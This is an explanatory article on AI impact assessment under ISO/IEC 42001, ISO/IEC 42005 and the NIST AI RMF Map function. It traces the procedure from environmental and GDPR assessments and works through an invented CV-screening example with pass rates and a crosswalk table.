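# AI impact assessment in voluntary standards: ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

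## What is an impact assessment, and how did it come into AI standards?

An impact assessment is a documented study of how a planned project or system may affect people and their surroundings. It is meant to inform a decision, so it has to be done before the decision is made. US law has required such studies for major federal projects since 1970, and EU law has required them for risky uses of personal data since 2018. Since 2023, voluntary standards have extended the practice to artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two of these standards, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessments for AI and ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages AI in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes another, the AI Risk Management Framework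 (AI RMF).

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines an AI system impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering impacts on individuals, groups of individuals and societies. The organisation that develops, provides or uses the AI carries out the assessment itself.

An impact assessment differs from the kinds of risk assessment most companies already do mainly in whose losses it counts. ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are usually the organisation's own. If a bank scores loan applicants with a model, its risk assessment will list fines, lawsuits, bad debts and bad press. An impact assessment will list the applicants whom the bank wrongly turns down because of the model, and how the refusal harms them. The two lists overlap where the people harmed can complain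 or sue. But if an applicant never learns that a model was involved, the harm may never cost the bank anything, so the risk assessment may omit it.

Impact assessment and risk assessment overlap. NIST counts harm to people as a risk, and a company can do the same. In the introduction to the published ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC (2025) expect an organisation to use what it learns about impacts on people in its overall risk assessment. They also count good effects as impacts, which a list of things that could go wrong would miss.

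### The environmental procedure

The environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the oldest of these procedures in law. Congress created it in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The European Community followed with a directive in 1985. The current EIA Directive dates from 2011 and was substantially amended in 2014.

The procedure starts with screening, which determines whether a project needs a full assessment. The EU directive lists projects that always need one, such as oil refineries and motorways. For projects on a second list, each member state sets thresholds or has an authority examine the case, normally within 90 days of receiving the developer's information. NEPA applies to "major Federal actions", which can include granting a permit to a private company. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental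 Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) describes three levels of review. An agency can exclude a whole category of actions from detailed review because they normally have no significant effect (a "categorical exclusion"). It writes a shorter environmental assessment where it expects no significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. Where it expects significant effects, it must write a "detailed statement", usually called an environmental impact statement.

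The next step is scoping, which determines what the study will cover. In the US, the agency publishes a notice of intent and invites the public to suggest alternatives and identify likely impacts. Under the EU directive, a developer may ask the authority for an opinion on the scope, and the authority must then give one.

An EIA covers alternatives to a project as well as the damage the project would do. NEPA requires agencies to study "technically and economically feasible alternatives" and to analyse the option of doing nothing. The EU rule is looser. The developer must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and give the main reasons for its choice, so readers can still question, for example, why a road has to go through a marsh.

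The next step is to write the report. In the United States, the responsible agency is accountable for the report even when the company behind the project drafts it. In the EU, the developer writes it with the help of competent experts, and the authority checks it. An EU report describes the project, its likely significant effects and the measures to address them, and includes a summary for lay readers. US agencies must make the report and the views of other expert agencies available to the President and the public, according to the statutory text reproduced by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

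The public can then comment. EU law gives people at least 30 days to respond to the report. In the US, the usual sequence as of September 2024 was a draft statement with at least 45 days for comment, a final statement, a 30-day wait, and a formal record of decision (House Natural Resources Committee, 2024).

A public authority makes that decision, and it does not have to choose the greenest option. The Council on Environmental Quality says NEPA "does not mandate particular results or substantive outcomes". An EU authority must take the report and the comments duly into account and give a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects. If it approves the project, it attaches any environmental conditions to the consent. In both systems, people can challenge in court how the procedure was handled, which is a large part of why agencies and developers take the procedure seriously.

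Monitoring comes last and is the weakest step. Since the 2014 amendments, an EU consent must include monitoring of significant harmful effects where appropriate. NEPA's own text contains no general duty to check whether the predictions came true.

### US practice since 2025

Much of the US sequence came from regulations that no longer exist. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued them in 1978 under an order from President Carter, and they bound every federal agency. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. The Council concluded that it "may lack authority" to bind other agencies without the order, and on 25 February 2025 it issued an interim rule removing the regulations. It received about 108,000 comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, and made the removal final on 8 January 2026 with no changes to the rule's text.

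Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures, which many departments, including Energy, Defense and Interior, rewrote around the start of July 2025. The duties in the statute still apply, but the 45-day comment period for drafts is no longer a government-wide rule, so how much say the public gets depends far more on which agency is in charge.

The Supreme Court also limited judicial review under NEPA, ruling on 29 May 2025 that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" in such cases. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a planned railway for crude oil in Utah. The agency had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might lead to elsewhere, and the Court held that it did not have to.

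Congress has now changed the statute too. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) lists the bill's new limits on how long lawsuits can last and on the scope and length of NEPA reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) describes the bill as introduced, and the enacted text may differ. That version took more activities out of the definition of a major federal action, let an equivalent state or tribal review replace the federal one, and gave agencies 180 days to revise their procedures. If that deadline survived, agencies that rewrote their rules in 2025 must do so again by about June 2027.

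The bill also limited lawsuits against projects. The environmental lawyer Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, calculated that opponents of a project would have 150 days to sue instead of six years. Bookbinder thinks the bill as a whole "effectively repeals" NEPA, but considers the shorter deadline less important because people who followed a review closely can decide within 150 days. A condition on who may sue could matter more. A summary of late amendments by the Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW) mentions a provision that ties the right to sue to participation in the comment period. A neighbour who hears of a project late could therefore lose that right.

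### The data protection procedure

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is newer and much less public. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for the assessment. The controller must complete it before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly where the processing uses new technology.

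Article 35 names three cases that always count:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of data on criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place

The first case covers much of what companies do with AI, such as a lender refusing credit based on an automated profile. National regulators list other processing that needs a DPIA, and may list processing that does not need one.

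The document must at a minimum describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures the controller will take against those risks. The necessity test can end the project, because if the controller could achieve the same purpose with less data, better security would not make the processing necessary.

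A controller that has a data protection officer (an in-house or contracted adviser whose independence the GDPR protects) must seek that officer's advice on the DPIA. It must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests or security. The controller decides when this is appropriate. It has no duty to publish the DPIA, so outsiders will often not know that one exists.

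The regulator normally becomes involved only at the end of a DPIA. Under Article 36, the controller must consult it before starting the processing if the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures. If the regulator thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. A controller that judges its own measures sufficient doesn't have to consult the regulator, but it must review the assessment when the risk changes. Failing to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

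The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The basic duty to carry out a DPIA would stay. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, would replace the national lists with one EU-wide list. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the Board would also have to prepare a common template and method, and would list both processing that needs a DPIA and processing that does not.

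EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that harmonisation can be a legitimate aim, but warns that relying more on exemptions like those in the second list could reduce regulators' role in prior consultation and leave more of the judgement to controllers. The concern is fair, because much of the procedure already depends on the controller's own view of the risk. Governments were still exchanging draft wording in January 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). In June, the think tank La villa numeris expected the changes to be adopted by the end of the year (*GDPR*, 2026). Until they take effect, Articles 35 and 36 apply as described here.

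### From law to voluntary standards

Researchers and governments began adapting these procedures to algorithms before the standards bodies did. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies, drawing openly on the environmental and privacy models. Canada's federal government made a version compulsory for its own automated decision systems in 2019. ISO/IEC 42005 also shows a link to earlier kinds of assessment, since its final draft lists abbreviations for environmental, privacy and human rights impact assessments.

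ISO and IEC are non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards organisations. These members send experts to technical committees. The two bodies have a joint committee on information technology, and its subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005.

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* says that drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government.

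ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles, reviews and records, including a requirement to assess the impacts of AI systems. An outside auditor can check an organisation against these requirements and issue a certificate. ISO/IEC 42005 is a guidance standard that explains how to carry out the assessment. It uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ISO's drafting rules, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. The AI RMF sets out outcomes and suggested actions, and NIST does not certify anyone against it either.

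All three documents are voluntary, and ISO, IEC and NIST cannot fine a company that ignores them. A company may still have to follow one because a customer's contract or a public tender requires certification, or because a statute refers to the standard. Companies can also adopt a standard because they find it useful or because a certificate looks good. Anyone can download the AI RMF for free, but ISO (2025) sells the 39-page ISO/IEC 42005 for 181 Swiss francs, so members of the public must buy it to find out what a company should have done.

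The documents appeared in this order:

- January 2023: NIST releases version 1.0 of the AI RMF, which it is now revising.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- May 2025: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42005, which IEC (2025) dates to 28 May.

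## How does an organisation assess an AI system under the ISO standards?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires impact assessments but gives little detail on how to do them, so most of the method comes from ISO/IEC 42005.

### The duty in ISO/IEC 42001

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text of ISO/IEC 42001, which India has adopted without changes. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take account of the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It can share the result "where appropriate" with interested parties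 that it chooses.

Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to carry out its planned impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur", and to keep the results of all of them. The matching clause on risk assessment, 8.2, also covers changes that have already happened. Read literally, the two clauses mean that if a vendor updates a model without warning, the customer must redo its risk assessment but can leave the impact assessment until the next planned date. This difference may be a drafting error. Neither 6.1.4 nor 8.4 sets the interval or expressly requires the organisation to finish its first assessment before it starts using the system.

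Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 does not limit the assessment to systems with high potential impact, although *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as a duty for those systems. But the guidance in Annex B suggests that an organisation define when an assessment is needed, such as when a system has a critical purpose, is highly automated or uses sensitive data. An organisation that follows this guidance could therefore end up with roughly the limit Dhiman describes.

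Annex A then lists 38 "controls", which are measures that keep a risk in check or change it. Four of them concern impact assessment:

- A.5.2: establish a process for assessing consequences throughout the system's life cycle
- A.5.3: document the results and keep them for a defined period
- A.5.4: assess and document impacts on individuals and groups throughout the life cycle
- A.5.5: do the same for impacts on society

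An organisation can leave out a control, but it must draw up a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify an exclusion on the grounds that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no outside rule requires it.

An organisation gains little by excluding an A.5 control, because it may exclude controls but not clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4. A company that drops A.5.5 must still assess consequences for societies under 6.1.4. Dropping the control mainly removes detail, such as the express duty to cover the whole life cycle.

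Annex B recommends considering, among other things, effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights. It singles out the needs of children, older people, people with impairments and workers. An organisation that doesn't follow some of this guidance doesn't have to explain why.

### The process in ISO/IEC 42005

Much of ISO/IEC 42005 is behind a paywall. The free preview of the final draft, dated January 2025, stops partway through clause 5.6, and the free preview of the published edition contains only headings and an introduction. The best public account of the later clauses is a summary by the law firm CMS, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. The summary uses "must" for what are only recommendations in the standard.

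ISO/IEC 42001 defines an AI system impact assessment as a process by which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses impacts. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 has a slightly weaker definition, in which the organisation only has to have "considered" them. An organisation that wants to meet ISO/IEC 42001 should follow the stronger definition.

Clauses 5.1 to 5.6 of the final draft cover how to set up the process. ISO/IEC recommend a consistent approach but accept that it will vary with an organisation's circumstances, including the law, local values, the organisation's appetite for risk and the competition it faces.

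The organisation should decide when to assess, how thoroughly, and when it can reuse an old assessment. It can also screen systems first, which the standard calls triage. If it chooses to assess only "high-risk" systems, it should write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shorter version of the assessment to decide whether a system needs the full one. Triage saves work on systems such as spell-checkers, but an organisation that defines high risk narrowly will do few full assessments.

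Under the draft, an organisation should consider a new assessment when there is a change in, for example, the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, the law or the places where the organisation operates. The organisation should assess the change before making it, a point on which the draft is clearer than clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001.

An assessment can cover a whole system or one component that people use directly. The organisation should describe its own role, for example as the supplier of the data or of the model. Where several AI systems work together, it should consider whether to assess them as one, since a seemingly harmless change to one part can alter how the combined system affects people.

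Clause 5.6 covers responsibilities. Someone has to set the scope, find the resources, arrange approval and report the results. Someone should also work with the people who can contribute, who in the draft's examples range from developers and sales staff to lawyers and labour representatives. The organisation should choose people with the right experience and access to the information they need.

Clause 5.7 covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The final draft defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on people or societies, and a "restricted use" as one that laws, company policies or contracts constrain. According to CMS, organisations should base their thresholds on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and should document what happens when a use crosses a threshold, such as a further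 review or a referral to senior staff.

Clauses 5.8 to 5.12 cover the steps from performing the assessment to monitoring. According to CMS, the organisation assesses how large and how likely each impact is and records how its objectives interact, since a measure that helps privacy may make unfairness harder to detect. It then decides how to report the results inside and outside the organisation while protecting sensitive information. The approval procedure should specify who signs off and when someone outside the organisation must check the work. After approval, the organisation monitors the system and periodically reviews the assessment.

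### The record and the annexes

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42005 sets out what to document in an assessment. The headings of the published edition cover the scope, the system and its purpose, the data, the algorithms and models, the deployment environment, the interested parties, the impacts, and the measures to address them. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, lists similar topics, including misuse as well as intended and unintended use.

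In the final draft, an intended use is one the system is designed for, and an unintended use is any other. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is narrower than unintended use. It covers uses that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, if a busy recruiter is likely to treat a score as a final decision, the employer should record this as a foreseeable misuse.

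The published edition has five annexes, all of them informative, so they add help and no further recommendations that an organisation has to meet:

- Annex A links the guidance to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.
- Annex B does the same for ISO/IEC 23894, the ISO guide to managing AI risk, and explains how risk management differs from impact assessment.
- Annex C classifies harms and benefits under objectives such as fairness, privacy, reliability and environmental impact.
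- Annex D helps an organisation coordinate the assessment with others it already does, such as privacy or human rights assessments, so that it doesn't collect the same facts twice.
- Annex E is an example template of about seven pages.

Clause 6.9 of ISO/IEC 42005 includes measures against harm in the impact assessment, so impact and risk assessments overlap. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, by the British technology trade association techUK, separates them more sharply when it explains the distinction in Annex B. It says that impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts while risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. In the final draft, the template's headings follow clause 6 closely, but none is for measures against harm, so an organisation that copies the template should check that it has recorded them somewhere.

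### An invented example: screening CVs

In this invented example, an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women, and buys a tool that decides which CVs a recruiter will read. Before putting the tool into use, the employer tests it on last year's applications. It passes 1,800 men (30%) and 840 women (21%), so the women's pass rate is 0.7 times the men's. At the men's rate, 1,200 women would have passed, 360 more than did.

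The table shows where the facts would go under the headings of the published ISO/IEC 42005.

| Clause | Subject | What the employer could write |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Scope | The whole screening tool; the vendor develops it and the employer uses it |
| 6.3 | System, purpose and uses | Intended use: choosing which CVs recruiters read. Unintended use: choosing staff for redundancy |
| 6.4 | Data | The vendor's training data, including any past hiring decisions; the employer's 10,000 trial applications |
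| 6.5 | Algorithms and models | The type and version of the model, the pass mark, and whether career breaks lower a score |
| 6.6 | Deployment environment | The countries and languages involved, and the link to the employer's recruitment software |
| 6.7 | Interested parties | Directly affected: the 6,000 men and 4,000 women. Others: recruiters, unions and the vendor |
| 6.8.2 | Benefits and harms | 7,360 fewer CVs to read; pass rates of 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7, and 360 fewer women |
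| 6.8.3 | Failures and foreseeable misuse | The tool misreads scanned CVs; recruiters use the scores to rank the people who pass |
| 6.9 | Measures | A change to the model, human checks on rejected CVs, or a decision not to use the tool |

The employer knows its applicants but can't complete the assessment alone, because only the vendor knows how it trained the model. Control A.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. The employer should ask for the training information before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

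With this many applicants, chance is not a plausible explanation for the nine-point gap in pass rates. But the gap doesn't by itself prove that the tool treats equally qualified people differently, and the employer should compare it with the gap in its recruiters' earlier decisions. If the recruiters passed 30% of both sexes, the tool has created the gap. If they passed 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap existed before the tool, which has slightly narrowed it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) takes a similar approach to a recruitment case, analysing the provider's tool and the employer's existing process separately before modelling ways to combine them.

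The employer then has to decide whether 0.7 is acceptable. It sets its own thresholds under clause 5.7 of ISO/IEC 42005 and its own criteria for acceptable risk under clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. It could borrow the rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would fail that test, but it would pass if the employer set the threshold at 0.65 instead.

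The employer also has to weigh the time saved against the harm to women. If a recruiter takes six minutes to read a CV, the tool saves 736 hours a year, but Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has no formula for comparing those hours with women's lost chances. Having recruiters read every rejected CV would remove most of the harm, but it would also use up all the time saved. Reading only the CVs just below the pass mark would take less time and help some of the 360. Lowering the pass mark for women alone would close the measured gap, but it may break discrimination law. If the vendor finds that the model penalises career breaks and fixes it, the employer should run the trial again.

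The employer also decides whether to consult applicants or only its own staff, who signs off the assessment, whether anyone outside sees it, and how soon to repeat it. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the employer's designated management to approve the plan for treating the risks and to accept any remaining risk. Those managers could accept the ratio of 0.7 and start using the tool. The standard requires the employer to commit to meeting applicable requirements, which can include discrimination law, but it sets no pass rate of its own.

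### What a certificate shows

An employer can do all this and obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The auditor checks whether the employer has a process for assessing impacts, follows it, keeps the results and considers them in its risk assessment. The employer could meet all these requirements while its tool still passes 30% of men and 21% of women.

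The certificate therefore covers the organisation, not any one product. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical equipment, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. If the vendor of the screening tool advertises a certificate, the employer learns something about how the vendor is run but still needs to run its own trial of the tool.

Under clause 4.3, an organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system, so a company could include its customer service chatbot and leave out recruitment. Anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope and ask for the statement of applicability, which shows the controls the company left out.

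There seems to be no reliable public count of the organisations that hold a certificate, so a vendor's claim that certification has become normal should carry little weight.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that came into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) and AI used in listed fields such as education, credit and employment (Annex III). CV screening falls under employment. The Act gives different duties to the "provider" that supplies a system (here, the vendor) and the "deployer" that uses it (here, the employer).

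Following either ISO standard does not by itself satisfy the Act. A system is legally presumed to meet the relevant requirements when it complies with a "harmonised" European standard, meaning one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. In January 2026, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reported that the set of harmonised standards was still incomplete and that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically mean compliance with the Act. Following ISO/IEC 42005 does even less to establish compliance, since it contains only guidance. The British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), states that compliance with the standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

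Article 27 of the Act has its own impact assessment, on fundamental rights, which some deployers must do before first using a system and update as needed. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) lists these deployers as public bodies, private operators that provide public services, and organisations that use high-risk AI to assess creditworthiness or the risks in life and health insurance.

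The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. A good record under ISO/IEC 42005 would contain much of this, but the deployer must also report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Even a harmonised standard might not help much, because the presumption of conformity in the Act as adopted in 2024 covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems and certain duties for general-purpose models, but not the assessment required by Article 27.

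The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus. Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the products in Annex I. Article 27 is a high-risk duty for Annex III uses, so the December 2027 date should apply to it.

If the invented employer is an ordinary private company, it would not need an Article 27 assessment. It would still have a deployer's other duties under the Act, and it would probably need a DPIA under the GDPR, because the tool evaluates people automatically and they can miss out on a job as a result. If a city council bought a newly released tool of the same kind after 2 December 2027, it would have to complete the Article 27 assessment before using it to screen any CVs.

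## What does NIST's Map function ask for, and how far does it match ISO/IEC 42005?

The AI RMF is a general framework for managing risk and has no separate procedure for impact assessment. Most of that work falls under Map, one of the four functions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Govern covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. Map establishes the context of a particular AI system and characterises its likely impacts. Under Measure, the organisation tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first and how to respond when something goes wrong.

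The framework's four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Map has five of the categories and 18 of the subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as a documented risk tolerance, but does not specify how to achieve it. NIST suggests methods in an online companion, the Playbook, which has a chapter on each function.

### Context and categorisation

MAP 1.1, the broadest subcategory, asks the organisation to understand and document what the system is for, where it will run, who will use it, and which laws and norms apply there. The organisation should also consider good and bad impacts on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, the assumptions behind its expectations, and how it will test the system. An organisation that did this thoroughly would already have much of an ISO/IEC 42005 record.

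The Playbook chapter, NIST's *Map*, adds two useful suggestions. One is to ask whether a method without AI, perhaps a mostly manual one, would give more trustworthy results. The other is to trace how technical changes affect decisions about people. In NIST's example, changing what a model optimises can alter how many candidates get a job interview.

The rest of MAP 1 is mostly about the organisation itself:

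- MAP 1.2: a team with varied skills and backgrounds establishes the context
- MAP 1.3 and 1.4: the organisation documents its goals for AI and the business value of the system
- MAP 1.5: it decides how much risk it will tolerate
- MAP 1.6: the people involved understand the system's requirements, such as respect for users' privacy, and take social effects into account in the design

In MAP 2, called categorisation, the organisation defines the system's task and method (2.1) and documents the system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output (2.2). Unlike the EU AI Act, MAP 2 doesn't sort systems into risk classes. MAP 2.3 concerns scientific soundness, including whether the data are representative and whether the system measures what it is supposed to measure. A hiring tool that predicts which applicants past managers would have liked fails the second of these checks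 if the employer reads its score as a measure of ability.

Map has no screening step. The closest provision elsewhere in the framework is GOVERN 1.3, under which an organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance.

### Benefits, costs and suppliers

The organisation should identify the system's potential benefits (MAP 3.1) and its potential costs (MAP 3.2), "including non-monetary costs", from errors or from the way the system works. The Playbook breaks the task of identifying costs into four questions: who could be harmed, what could be harmed, when, and how. Where the harm isn't obvious, NIST suggests working through these questions with people outside the team and with the communities that may be affected. The organisation should also keep evaluating the cost of failures after launch, so it can reconsider whether to use the system.

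MAP 3.2 ties these costs to the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines as readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. That is awkward when other people, such as rejected job applicants, bear most of these costs.

Under MAP 3.3, the organisation limits the system's scope by specifying where it will use the system. NIST notes that an open-ended public chatbot has many risks that are hard to map, whereas one that gives templated answers along a fixed path is much easier to assess. MAP 3.4 covers the skills of the people who operate the system, and MAP 3.5 covers human oversight.

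MAP 4 extends risk mapping to components from other companies. The organisation needs a way to map these components' technical and legal risks, including infringement of intellectual property (4.1), and should identify its own controls for them (4.2). The Playbook suggests reviewing suppliers' contracts, test results and update schedules, and treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. If a vendor won't explain how it trained a model, the buyer can record the refusal as a finding.

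### Impacts on people

Under MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, good or bad. It can draw on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and feedback from outsiders. The Playbook recommends using the same scale for all the organisation's AI systems. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green, or it can be based on simulations or economic models.

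NIST describes risk as a composite of likelihood and magnitude but gives no formula for combining them. In the CV-screening example, the lower pass rate for women is nearly certain to recur, while a leak of the applications is unlikely but could affect every applicant. An employer could rate both risks amber even though they call for different responses, so the separate estimates of likelihood and magnitude are worth keeping alongside the rating.

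MAP 5.2 asks for staff and practices to support regular engagement with "relevant AI actors" and to use their feedback on the system's effects. How much this requires depends on who counts as an AI actor. NIST uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers those who play an active role in a system's life cycle. A job applicant whose CV was scored by an AI tool hardly fits that definition. But an appendix to the framework lists affected individuals and communities among "additional AI actors", even if they never interact with the system. The wider reading fits a category about impacts better, but a company that consults only its developers and customers could defend the narrower one.

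In the Playbook, NIST recommends starting this engagement when the organisation first formulates the system. It also recommends finding a team independent of design and development, inside or outside the organisation, to assess the impacts. MAP 5.2 itself contains neither recommendation, so an organisation can claim to have achieved the outcome without following them.

### The decision that Map informs

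After completing Map, an organisation should know enough to make what NIST calls an "initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The decision is initial because the main testing comes later, under Measure. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation should then decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether work on it should proceed. An employer could therefore reject a CV-screening tool either before or after a trial.

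Development and deployment should stop where the risk is unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring. But NIST does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance. Organisations should follow any limits that their sector or the law already sets, and define reasonable ones where none exist. The Playbook suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, and considering a "no-go" decision if the risks are too difficult to map.

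According to the Playbook, go/no-go decisions should also remain independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. A company would probably struggle to achieve this, since GOVERN 2.3 makes its own executives responsible for risk decisions.

Organisations don't have to do all of Map, because NIST lets them choose which categories and subcategories to apply. Once they have a governance structure, they can also take the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map. A company could therefore skip MAP 5, never estimate how its system affects people, and still truthfully say it uses the AI RMF. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, however, it would have to do the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4. A customer whose vendor claims to follow the AI RMF should ask which subcategories the vendor has applied.

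### The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005

NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is a table that matches parts of the AI RMF with parts of the ISO guidance. It is based on the draft international standard, an earlier stage than the final draft, and lists counterparts for 11 of the AI RMF's 19 categories, including four of the five in Map.

| Map category | Matching clauses in the ISO/IEC 42005 draft |
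|---|---|
| MAP 1: context | 6.2 (scope), 6.3.3 to 6.3.5 (purpose and uses), 6.6.1 and 6.6.2 (places, languages and deployment environment), 6.7 (interested parties) |
| MAP 2: categorisation | 5.5 and 6.2 (scope), 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 (description and capabilities), 6.4 (data), 6.5 (algorithms and models) |
| MAP 3: capabilities, benefits and costs | 6.3.1 to 6.3.5 (description, capabilities, purpose and uses) |
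| MAP 4: third-party components | None |
| MAP 5: impacts | 6.8.1 to 6.8.3 (benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse) |

An organisation with a finished ISO/IEC 42005 record can reuse much of it for Map. But the crosswalk matches whole categories, and some of the matches are loose. It matches MAP 3 to the clauses that describe the system and its uses, although MAP 3.1 and 3.2 are about benefits and costs, which fit better with clause 6.8.2 on benefits and harms. It matches GOVERN 5, on engagement with people outside the team, to clause 6.7 on interested parties, but identifying those people in a document is a smaller task than collecting their feedback and acting on it.

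The eight categories without a counterpart are GOVERN 3, GOVERN 6, MAP 4, MEASURE 1 and all four in Manage. NIST gives no reasons, but most of the gaps are easy to explain. GOVERN 3 deals with workforce diversity, whereas the ISO final draft calls for people with suitable experience and access to information. GOVERN 6 and MAP 4 concern suppliers. ISO/IEC 42005 has no clause devoted to suppliers, so a buyer needs to add questions about contracts and intellectual property. MEASURE 1 is about choosing metrics, and a company that follows the ISO process could still need another source to choose a fairness measure.

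The blank rows for Manage partly reflect a real division of labour, since Manage includes responding to incidents, monitoring suppliers and switching systems off, but they also make the two documents look further apart than they are. The crosswalk omits clause 6.9, on measures against harm, although that clause is close to MANAGE 2, on strategies to increase benefits and reduce negative impacts. It also omits clause 5.7, on thresholds, although MAP 1.5, on risk tolerance, is an obvious match.

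So a company that relied on the crosswalk alone might write its thresholds and countermeasures twice, or conclude that one of the documents doesn't require them. The company would do better to add both clauses to its own copy of the crosswalk.

### The revision of the framework

NIST had planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, but in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House tasked the agency with removing references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to a note added to the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

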